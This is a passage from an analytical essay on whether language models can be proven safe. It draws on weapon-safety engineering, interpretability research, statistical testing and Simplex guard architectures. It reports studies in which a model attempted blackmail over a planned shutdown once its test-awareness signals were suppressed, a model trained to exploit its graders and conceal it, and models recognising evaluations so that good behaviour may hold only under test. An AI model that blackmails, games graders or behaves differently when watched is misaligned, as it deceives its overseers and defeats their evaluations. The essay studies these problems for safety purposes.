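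The condition on the inputs has the same problem. Nobody can define the set of all photographs that show a pedestrian, so the competition uses boxes around particular photographs. The boxes are defined exactly, but a proof about them doesn't establish whether the network recognizes pedestrians in general, which is what a driver would want to know.

### If computing were free

A computer with unlimited speed and memory could run the model on all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, so scale would no longer be an obstacle. NP-completeness would not matter, because it only concerns how long a search takes. Rice's theorem would not be an obstacle either, as long as the prompts and answers had a fixed maximum length.

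Such a computer could answer any exact question about the model. It could determine whether any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes the model reveal a certain password, or whether a hidden phrase in the prompt makes it write code that fails a given test. These results would be valuable, but nobody can get them for a frontier model today because the scale of the computation is too great.

But even the simplest exact property would take some thought to specify. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, and a program then picks one at random according to these probabilities. If the program can pick any token, the model can produce any string, so a specification that it never produces a forbidden one would be false. The specification would instead have to limit the probability of a forbidden string, for example to one in a million for each prompt, much as Walske did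 for weapons. It would also need exceptions, because any model that follows instructions would exceed this limit when a prompt asks it to repeat a forbidden string.

Unlimited computing would not remove the obstacle of specification. A computer could list every prompt and the network's answers, but the list would not show which answers are harmful. Training a judge to label them would not solve this, because a judge learns from examples that people have labeled, and unlimited computing doesn't supply more labels or settle the cases on which people disagree. The computer could train many judges and find every answer on which they differ, but there would be too many for people to review. It also could not find the mistakes that all the judges share.

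Sandia's engineers did not have to define a dangerous accident, because every path to an accidental detonation needs energy to reach certain parts, and an engineer can measure energy at a switch. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for language models, one that every path to harm requires and that a simple device could measure.

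## What interpretability would have to show

Nobody has yet found a structure in a large trained network that could support a proof that the network is safe. Researchers in *interpretability*, who explain a network's behavior in terms of its internal computations, hope to find one.

An explanation can be correct and still be far too incomplete for a proof. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission before it deletes a folder. Researchers could aim for any of the following:

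- an *explanation of one output*, which identifies the words in this prompt that led the agent to ask this time;
- a *mechanism* behind one behavior, which describes how the network generally separates risky commands from routine ones;
- a *complete account*, which covers every route by which the network can produce a delete command and establishes that none of them skips the question.

Only a complete account of a system can support the claim that it will never do something. In a strong link, the right signal opens the switch through the steel teeth, but the safety claim also depends on the barrier, because the teeth have no effect on energy that goes around the switch.

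### Explaining one output

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) explains individual outputs of a language model with *attribution graphs*. The units of a network are hard to interpret because many respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so the team trains a substitute for part of the network, made of up to 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many match a concept people can name. The graph for a prompt shows which features were active and how much each contributed to the others and to the output.

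In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and from there to a feature for "DAG". The researchers test such graphs by changing a feature's activity in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. It generally does, with some deviations.

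Each step of the method loses something. The substitute, running on its own, produced the same next token as an 18-layer model on only 50% of the test prompts, although the team had left out the easiest ones. For each graph, the team adds a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but the correction is unexplained and applies only to that prompt. Pruning a graph to a tenth of its nodes typically reduces the behavior explained by 20%, and often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The graphs also don't explain why the network moved information from one word to another, which is the main thing one would want to know for many prompts.

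When the team applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, it found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and its published examples come from that quarter. This success rate is impressive for a model of this size, but each graph would cover only one prompt even if they all succeeded. The team also studied the connections between features that hold for all prompts. These worked for the addition of small numbers but were often harder to interpret than the graphs.

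### Finding a mechanism

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make networks readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two completions. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected units, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

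One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and a later part of the network copies this information to where the quotation ends.

Another task is to close a simple list with one bracket or a nested list with two. The circuit averages the opening brackets over all the tokens so far and closes two if the average is high enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. In 20 tokens they average 0.1, so it wrongly closes only one. The researchers predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, then produced it in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. They also made the model close two brackets after a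 simple list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it.

A mechanism that predicts new failures is much more than an explanation of one output, but Gao and colleagues established these mechanisms only for the inputs in their tasks. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may matter for other inputs, and some of the circuit's nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. The threshold for counting a circuit as successful is also fairly modest, equivalent to giving the right completion a probability of roughly 86%.

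A safety claim concerns what a model does very rarely, and small circuits may be least informative about such behavior. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a language model can reproduce the head of its output distribution, meaning the most likely next tokens, but a one-in-a-million command is in the tail.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be interpreted one at a time in sparse models, but not in ordinary models.

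### How far a complete account has got

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mathematical explanations of why neural networks perform as they do. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that the researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next largest that they seriously tried to understand has 432, and they failed.

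Under one strict test of understanding, an explanation must yield an estimate of a network's accuracy by deduction from its weights, without running the network on sample inputs. For a network with 10 parameters and lists of two numbers, researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions and worked out the network's behavior in each. They deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

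A long enough list of cases would also yield the accuracy, so ARC adds a second test, which measures the "surprise" in an explanation. Each fact that researchers read off the weights adds some bits if it could have turned out differently. The explanation of the 10-parameter network totals about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. In a deep network, going through the regions one by one would take far more bits than the weights contain, so it would not count as understanding.

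The 432-parameter network takes a list of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what some of its 16 hidden units do. Two of them keep track of the largest number so far. If the sum of their values is M and the next number is x, the first unit becomes M and the second becomes ReLU(x − M). For the list 3, 5, 4, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0), so the sums are 3, 5 and 5. Three more units do variations of this. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the small errors in each approximation matter more as the explanation grows.

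Readers of the forum LessWrong tried to interpret the network in a thread that begins *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. One fitted a simple formula to four of the units. Another found that the network's internal state follows a spiral, whose angle encodes a position in the list. In reply to this second analysis, someone asked whether it could yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them.

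A safety claim can require less than full understanding. Verifiers have proved properties of the much larger ACAS Xu networks, although nobody has explained how those networks work. A complete account of one property only has to explain enough of the network to settle whether the property holds, but it is hard to know how much is enough.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) gave a precise answer for a very small network similar to a language model in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 2²⁴ possible inputs, which happens to be the number of possible sequences in a 24-event unique signal. The team trained 151 such networks, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

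*Attention* is the step in which the network assigns a weight to each of the four numbers. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, so 10 gets about 3.4 times as much as 9. The network then copies the numbers into its output in proportion to these weights. A direct path also connects the last number to the output, but it has little effect.

The researchers turn this into a guarantee in four steps.

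1. They state the claim: if all inputs are equally likely, the network's accuracy is at least b.
2. They write a program that calculates a number from the weights, and prove by hand that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are.
3. They use the explanation to let the program skip cases. For example, they prove that the network is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers. The program then only has to check the simpler ones.
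4. They run the program on the actual weights, and its result is b.

The proof in step 2 holds for any weights, so a mistaken explanation can lower b but cannot make the guarantee false. Where the explanation leaves something out, the program has to use the worst case.

On the input 9, 9, 9, 10, the 10 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 9s share the rest. Copying adds about 22 points to the score of a number that gets all the attention, so the 10 leads the 9 by only about 1.5 points. The direct path changes each score by about 2.5 points on average. If the program used only the size of this change and not its direction, it would have to allow for a 5-point shift in favor of the 9 and would count this input as a failure, even if the real network gets it right.

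The more a proof relies on the explanation instead of on checking cases, the weaker its guarantee becomes:

| What the proof does | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| runs the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| checks only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| also treats all sufficiently small numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| also approximates attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
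| also uses a cheaper limit on the approximation errors | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower, which is a real success for interpretability. But a guarantee of 95.3% still allows about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, while a limit of one in a million would allow 16. Running every input shows that the average network gets about 13,000 wrong even though its mechanism is correct, so no proof could have established that limit.

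The worst-case assumption overstates the error more in larger networks. If a hundred unexplained contributions each add or subtract 1 at random, their total is usually about 10 in either direction, but a proof has to allow for 100. The gap grows further when errors multiply from one part of the network to the next. When Gross and colleagues approximated each component of the attention step separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up.

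They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case, and ARC is working on estimates of this kind. Such an estimate assumes that the errors from the unexplained parts do not all add up. Weapon designers assume something similar about their two safety subsystems, but they deliberately make the two different. Training does not ensure such differences between the parts of a network, and an attacker can search for inputs on which the errors add up.

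*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers on compact proofs and recommends the method as a test for any mechanistic explanation, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof. The test is a good one, but so far no explanation of a large language model has come close to passing it, and premise 2, that no analysis with comparable coverage exists for a large learned policy, still holds.

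### Finding faults without proving their absence

An incomplete explanation can still reveal a fault, as the bracket circuit did. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) shows how much such an explanation can reveal in Anthropic's commercial models. For each token in the vocabulary, the paper's *Jacobian lens* calculates a pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later. Comparing the model's activity with these patterns gives a ranked list of words, many of which the model never outputs.

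In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads company emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. While the model processed the emails, the lens's list included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So its good behavior depended partly on internal signs that the situation was a test, and its outputs alone would not have shown how much.

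The lens also worked on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its graders and hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lists even for unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared for a comparison model without this training.

But an empty list does not show that a model is safe. The patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. They cover only concepts with single-token names, and some of the lists make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the part of the activity they can read, and they suspect that a well-practiced bad behavior might bypass that part.

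As a rough example, suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that their tool would detect nine out of ten such goals. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.1%. Finding nothing with five such tools would lower it to about one in a million, but only if their misses were independent, which is doubtful because all five would examine the same network. Researchers would also have to estimate the detection rate using goals they had planted, and natural ones may be harder to find.

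Sandia's burned circuit boards were useful in the same limited way, since they revealed faults but could not have proved a weapon safe.

### What to require

People disagree about how interpretable a model must be before anyone relies on it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use only models they can read directly for high-stakes decisions. She points out that an explanation added to an opaque model afterwards must be wrong in places, because a perfect one could replace the model. She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and previous offenses predict rearrest about as well as a proprietary scoring system used in American courts.

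Her argument is convincing for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts. For open-ended language, nobody has a readable model of comparable ability, and the inefficiency of sparse networks suggests that one will not come soon. Her rule would therefore exclude language models from high-stakes uses. For some of those uses that is the right result, and weapon designers have kept strong links mechanical for much the same reason. But readability alone would not be enough, since anyone can read a hash function and still be unable to answer simple questions about its outputs.

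A more flexible rule would ask for evidence in proportion to the hazard. A program that drafts emails might need none, while an agent that controls a power station would need an explained mechanism for each behavior that could cause a disaster. This would direct scarce research effort to the most hazardous systems. It also fits Gao and colleagues' suggestion to build a sparse counterpart of a frontier model only for a narrow set of behaviors, such as deception or refusal, and use it in safety cases.

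The evidence gets weaker as the hazard grows, because the most capable models are also the largest and the hardest to explain. For the worst hazards, the rule would require a complete account that nobody can supply, and developers would be tempted to offer whatever they have. They might also train a model until its readings look clean. Gurnee and colleagues showed that training can change the readings. They trained a model to write ethical reflections when asked, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then appeared more often in its lists even when nobody asked for a reflection. The model also became more honest, with its dishonesty score on one test falling from 0.25 to 0.07, but a developer under pressure to pass an inspection could get clean readings without making the model more honest.

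A confined model arguably needs no interpretability if someone can say exactly which actions are dangerous. The strong link is the best precedent, because it lets designers leave the weapon's wiring unexplained. If a small verified component can block every dangerous action, explaining the model behind it adds little to the safety claim, and the effort would be better directed at the component. Such a component can block a command to open a valve, but it can't block wrong medical advice unless it can tell which advice is wrong.

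## Whether testing can replace analysis

Premise 3 is that a "never" claim at very low probability needs analysis, because testing cannot establish it. Donnell holds this view about strong links, and testing a strong link often destroys the part. Testing a language model destroys nothing and may cost less than a cent, so the premise needs a separate check for networks.

### Three million trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on every trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to claim that p is below some limit look for a run of successes that would be unlikely if p were at the limit. If "unlikely" means at most 5%, they need

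(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Showing a failure probability below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, below one in a million about 3 million, and below one in a billion about 3 billion. Wolfgang's estimate of tens or hundreds of thousands of parts for a one-in-a-million device was too low for this level of confidence.

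Engineers call the result "95% confidence". Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that there is a 95% probability that the system meets the limit.

Testing would take too long to show that aircraft software is reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so testers with one copy would wait, on average, over a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

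The same paper describes an exception. If a system receives an input only once a month, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A language model is somewhat similar, because its developer can run many copies at once without waiting for users to type. At an illustrative price of one cent per prompt, 3 million trials cost $30,000, but for an agent whose tasks cost $10 each, they cost $30 million. The number of trials is therefore not an obstacle to a one-in-a-million claim about short answers, but it can be for agents or stricter limits. A stricter limit may be necessary, because a model that answers a billion prompts a day and fails on one in a million fails a thousand times a day.

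### Fixing what the tests find

When a test reveals a failure, developers usually fix it and carry on. Butler and Finelli examined whether this gets them to a very low failure rate sooner. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft limit after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the common bugs show up early and only rare ones remain.

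A repair also raises the question of whether the earlier tests still count. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite a result that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to discard the old results and start the count again, although starting again may seem stricter. Neural networks call for more caution, because further training can change any of the weights, including those behind answers that used to be right.

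### Starting from prior evidence

The count of 3/p treats the system as a sealed box about which nobody knows anything. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after watching such a box work for t₀ hours. If the observer starts with no opinion, the probability that it will work for another t hours is

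t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has an even chance of running another thousand without one. Establishing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore takes a billion hours of testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby convert to about 115,000 years.

Engineers do know something about the box before they test it. They may have proved parts of the design correct, or built similar systems that worked for decades. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge as a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing begins. But hardly anyone can honestly state a complete prior, and the choice of prior greatly affects the result when there are few or no failures. *Conservative Bayesian inference* therefore requires only a partial statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that this software has no faults".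 Of the complete priors that fit this statement, it uses the one that gives the least favorable result.

Salako and Muhammad show how much the amount of testing required can depend on what the assessor assumes beforehand. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that some software will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities this prior gives to three broad ranges, and the calculation uses the worst case within each, the number rises to 46,861.

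The simplest version of the method can be worked out by hand. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the system never fails, and let b be the limit. If the system does violate the limit, the worst case is a failure rate just above b, since any higher rate would be easier to detect. After n trials without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than b is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ).

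For a limit of one in a million, reaching 95% takes the following numbers of trials:

| Prior confidence that the system never fails | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | none |

Most of the saving comes at the top of the range, where the assessor was already nearly convinced. Bloomfield and Rushby report a similar benefit for future operation. If an assessor starts out 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. In the worst case, the probability of getting through those 10n hours is about 96%, up from 95% before any testing.

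### What the prior must rest on

To justify 95% confidence, Zhao and colleagues would start from a track record, namely the fraction of similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Aircraft software has such a record. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements, and the accidents came instead from errors in the requirements.

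A short track record supports only a modest prior. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and 18 give 95%. The new product also has to be similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

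Large language models do not yet have this record. It would have to consist of models already known to meet the limit, and nobody has established that any model does. The other usual source of confidence is verification of the design, which is missing according to premise 2. Zhao and colleagues see the same gap in self-driving cars and suggest that prior confidence could come instead from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop.

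So the Bayesian reply mostly supports premise 3. Prior evidence can replace many trials, but evidence strong enough to do so comes from analysis, or from a history of systems that somebody analyzed.

### What the count assumes

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a model fails on one in 200 questions about drug interactions and never on anything else. If such questions make up one in 10,000 test prompts, the failure rate in testing is one in 2 million, which is within the limit. If they make up one in 100 prompts from real users, the actual failure rate is one in 20,000. More trials would not reveal the difference if testers kept drawing prompts from the same collection.

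Users can also look for failures. If ten particular letters at the start of a prompt disable a model's safety training, random testing will practically never find them, since there are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. But someone who learns the letters can cause a failure every time. A failure rate depends on the source of the inputs, so a rate measured on a sample of last month's prompts may not hold for prompts an adversary chooses.

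Independence is also easy to lose. Testers might produce 3 million prompts by filling each of 1,000 templates with 3,000 names and dates. If the model handles every version of a template the same way, they have effectively run 1,000 trials and can claim only that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand. Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that even small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative results.

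The system must also stay the same. Developers replace models every few months, and new instructions or tools can change an agent's behavior without changing its weights.

Finally, each trial must be judged a success or a failure. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that the remaining doubt was now about the test equipment and the *oracle*, the procedure that judges the outputs. People can't read 3 million answers, so the oracle for a language model is usually another model. If it misses one failure in five at random, testers can make up for this by running 3.75 million trials instead of 3 million, but if it misses every failure of a certain kind, they learn nothing about that kind. Even a correct record can have too little detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*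 (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. When the log shows that the monitor failed but not which error it made, attempts to use the data cautiously can still produce dangerously optimistic claims.

### Between the tested points

Sandia's engineers also draw conclusions about untested cases, but they can use physics to connect those cases to tested ones. Suppose they heat 30 capacitors until each one fails, and the failure temperatures average 200 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C. The average for all such capacitors is probably within 4 °C of 200. The engineers also know that more heat is worse, so a capacitor that failed at 200 °C would have failed in any hotter fire. If they knew nothing about heat and recorded only that all 30 capacitors failed as intended in one fire, they could claim only that fewer than about one in ten such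 capacitors would survive that fire.

Littlewood and Strigini consider the main difference between mechanical parts and software to be that an engineer can build a mechanical part to withstand more stress than it will ever meet, and test it at that higher stress. Software failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than from too much of something measurable.

Language models have no known counterpart to temperature in strong-link testing. A model that refuses a cleverly disguised request for a dangerous recipe may still answer a clumsy one in another language, so testers cannot run only the hardest prompts and infer how it will respond to the rest. Proofs of local robustness cover the untested inputs around a tested one, but for large models nobody can extend them beyond tiny neighborhoods.

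### Estimating rare outputs

Researchers have tried to learn more from each trial. ARC calls the problem *low probability estimation*, and Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods on small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Each method estimated how often random input from an exactly defined source would make a model rank one particular token first. The true rates were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. To find the true rates, the researchers ran the models about 4 billion times.

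One group of methods fitted a probability curve to the model's internal scores and extended it to values that never occurred in the sample. The other used *importance sampling*, which picks inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for that selection. Importance sampling gave better estimates than curve fitting, and both did better than plain counting.

A hypothetical example shows how importance sampling works. Suppose a certain word appears in one prompt in 100,000, and a model issues a forbidden command in response to one in ten prompts that contain it. The overall failure rate from this word is then one in a million, and 10,000 ordinary trials would have only about a 1% chance of producing any failure. If testers instead put the word into 5,000 of the 10,000 prompts, they see about 500 failures. They divide the failures by 5,000 and multiply by the word's real frequency,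 which gives an estimate of one in a million with a statistical error of about 4%.

Suppose a second word is equally rare and triggers the command every time, so the true rate is eleven in a million. The 5,000 ordinary prompts have only a 5% chance of containing that word, so the testers will probably still report one in a million, with an error of plus or minus 4% that covers only the triggers their search found.

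In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Anthropic researchers estimated the probability that a model would respond harmfully to each prompt in a sample. The highest of these probabilities followed a regular trend, which they extended to predict the worst prompt in a set up to a thousand times larger. Most of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the measured value. This is useful for judging risk before a release, but a model forecast to meet a limit of one in a million could still exceed it tenfold. The forecast also depends on the new prompts coming from the same source as the old ones.

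### Models that recognize tests

A capacitor melts at the same temperature in a laboratory and in an accident. A language model, however, receives its whole situation as input, including any signs that it is being tested. If those signs affect its behavior, a large number of trials can precisely measure how it behaves in tests without showing how it behaves in use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

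Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on training models not to act covertly. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) reports that covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less frequent. In one experimental training run, the rate at which the model recognized that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

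Models are unlikely to recognize tests at random. A scenario in which a model finds an unguarded password and a reason to use it looks far more like a test than a request for a soup recipe does. The tests most likely to reveal a dangerous action could therefore be the ones the model recognizes. If it always behaves well in those tests, millions of trials might contain almost no information about that action. If it instead recognized 20.6% of tests at random, the rest would still count, and testers would need 3.8 million trials instead of 3 million. The measured recognition rates may also be too low, because a model can detect a test without writing anything about it.

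In the blackmail test by Gurnee and colleagues, the model made no blackmail attempt in 180 runs, which by the formula above supports a claim that the rate is below 1.7%. When they suppressed the model's internal signs of fiction, the rate was 7.2%. This shows that the 1.7% bound applied only as long as the model treated the situation as fictional. The 7.2% is not an estimate of the rate in real use, because it comes from editing the network's internal activity.

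Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by replaying records of real work. This helps, but they must then show that the model cannot distinguish the tests from real work, which is another claim about rare behavior in a network that nobody can analyze.

Premise 3 therefore still holds for networks, though the number of trials is often the smallest difficulty. A developer could run 3 million prompts and still be unable to show that they represent the conditions in which the model might do harm.

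### Claims that testing can support

Testing works much better for modest claims. Suppose a company uses a model to copy the totals from invoices and can tolerate one mistake in a thousand. It draws 3,000 invoices at random from its own files, has people check the model's answers, and keeps the same model and instructions afterwards. If the check finds no mistakes, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most one in a thousand. It would probably matter little if the model recognized the test, since a model that misreads a smudged figure will misread it either way.

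Bloomfield and Rushby warn that valid statistical testing is very demanding even for a failure rate of one in a thousand, because the sample, the test equipment and the judgments all have to be right. They also call the number of tests needed after a failure "astronomical". That seems too pessimistic at this level, because if the company decides in advance to allow one mistake, it needs about 4,700 invoices instead of 3,000.

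The company can also keep checking a random sample of invoices after it starts using the model. This tests the model under the conditions in which it is used, and a change in the suppliers' paperwork will eventually show up in the results. But any mistakes found this way were made in real use. A company can live with that when a mistake means a wrong total that somebody corrects the following week, but nobody would accept finding a bomb's failures this way.

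## Guarding a learned controller with a small verified component

Developers who cannot show by proof or testing that a network will practically never do something dangerous can still try to stop its dangerous actions from taking effect. A *guard* is a small trusted component that checks each action of an untrusted component and can block or replace that action. Premise 4 of the argument is that no analyzable component can confine a large learned policy. Engineers have had a design for such a guard for machines that move since the 1990s, before many people wanted to use it with a neural network.

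### The Simplex architecture

The design began as a way to upgrade software in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes plants that kept outdated programs because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Taking a majority vote among three computers doesn't solve this problem, because two old computers outvote one upgraded computer, and if engineers upgrade two, a bug in the upgrade can determine the result. The paper's alternative, *Simplex*, keeps a simple controller ready to take over from the new one. In a demonstration, the researchers let audience members insert any bugs they liked into a program that was balancing a pendulum.

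Lui Sha gave the idea its best-known form in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. A verified checker then goes through the result once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the job, so the system always sorts correctly.

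A guard usually cannot check whether a steering command is correct, because there is no single right way to drive. It can check whether the machine would still be recoverable afterwards. The *fallback* is the simple, verified behavior to which the guard switches, and each control step goes like this:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, outputs a command.
2. The guard measures the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and calculates where the command could take it by the next step.
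3. If the fallback could still recover from there, the guard passes the command on. Otherwise it discards the command and the fallback takes over.
4. Once the machine is well clear of danger, the guard lets the complex controller resume.

### Recoverable states

The *recoverable set*, R, contains every state from which the fallback, starting immediately, would keep the machine out of harmful states permanently. The safety proof needs three facts: no state in R is harmful, the fallback never takes the machine out of R, and the guard passes a command only if the next state will also be in R. If the machine starts in R, it stays there, because every command it carries out has either passed the guard or come from the fallback. It therefore never reaches a harmful state.

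The network does not appear in this proof, so the proof holds for a network of any size, including a sabotaged one. Premise 4 is false as a general statement, since a guard of this kind can confine a policy that nobody understands. But the three facts are hard to establish, and for some policies nobody can establish them.

A vehicle driving at 10 m/s toward a wall is a simple case. Its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.2 s to start working. The vehicle covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 m before they do, and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m while braking, so it needs 12 m. For a speed v, a delay τ and a deceleration a, the distance is

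d(v) = vτ + v²/(2a),

and R contains every combination of speed and gap in which the gap is at least d(v).

The guard also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks every 0.1 s, the vehicle travels another 1 m before the next check, so the guard must act before the gap falls below 13 m. If the network can speed up the vehicle between checks, the guard must act sooner. At an acceleration of 3 m/s², the vehicle would cover 1.015 m and reach 10.3 m/s by the next check, and would then need 12.67 m to stop, so the guard must act at about 13.7 m. To set this distance, the designers need to know how hard the engine can accelerate the vehicle, but not when the network would do it.

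### Bounding the set with a Lyapunov function

For most machines, nobody can calculate the recoverable set exactly, so engineers look for a smaller set that they can prove lies inside it. They usually do this with a *Lyapunov function*, a formula V that gives every state a number. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls while the fallback is in control, like the height of a marble rolling down the inside of a bowl. A marble that can only roll downward never gets over the rim. Similarly, if V falls throughout the region where it is below some number c, a machine that starts in that region stays there.

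Consider a stick that a motor has to keep upright. Let x be its lean, in units chosen so that the motor's full force can just hold the stick at x = 1. In a simplified model, the lean changes at the rate

dx/dt = x + u,

where u is the motor's push and must lie between −1 and 1. The fallback pushes against the lean with u = −2x, or with full force if that exceeds the limit. Take V = x², which changes at the rate 2x(x + u). For a lean to the right of up to 1/2, this is −2x², which is negative. Between 1/2 and 1 the motor is at full force and the rate is 2x(x − 1), which is still negative. At 1 it reaches zero, and beyond that the stick falls whatever the motor does. Leans to the left work the same way, so the recoverable set contains every lean smaller than 1.

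An engineer who analyzed only the range where the motor is below its limit would find the set of leans smaller than 1/2. A guard based on this smaller set would be just as safe, but it would take control from the network more often.

### What the guard needs

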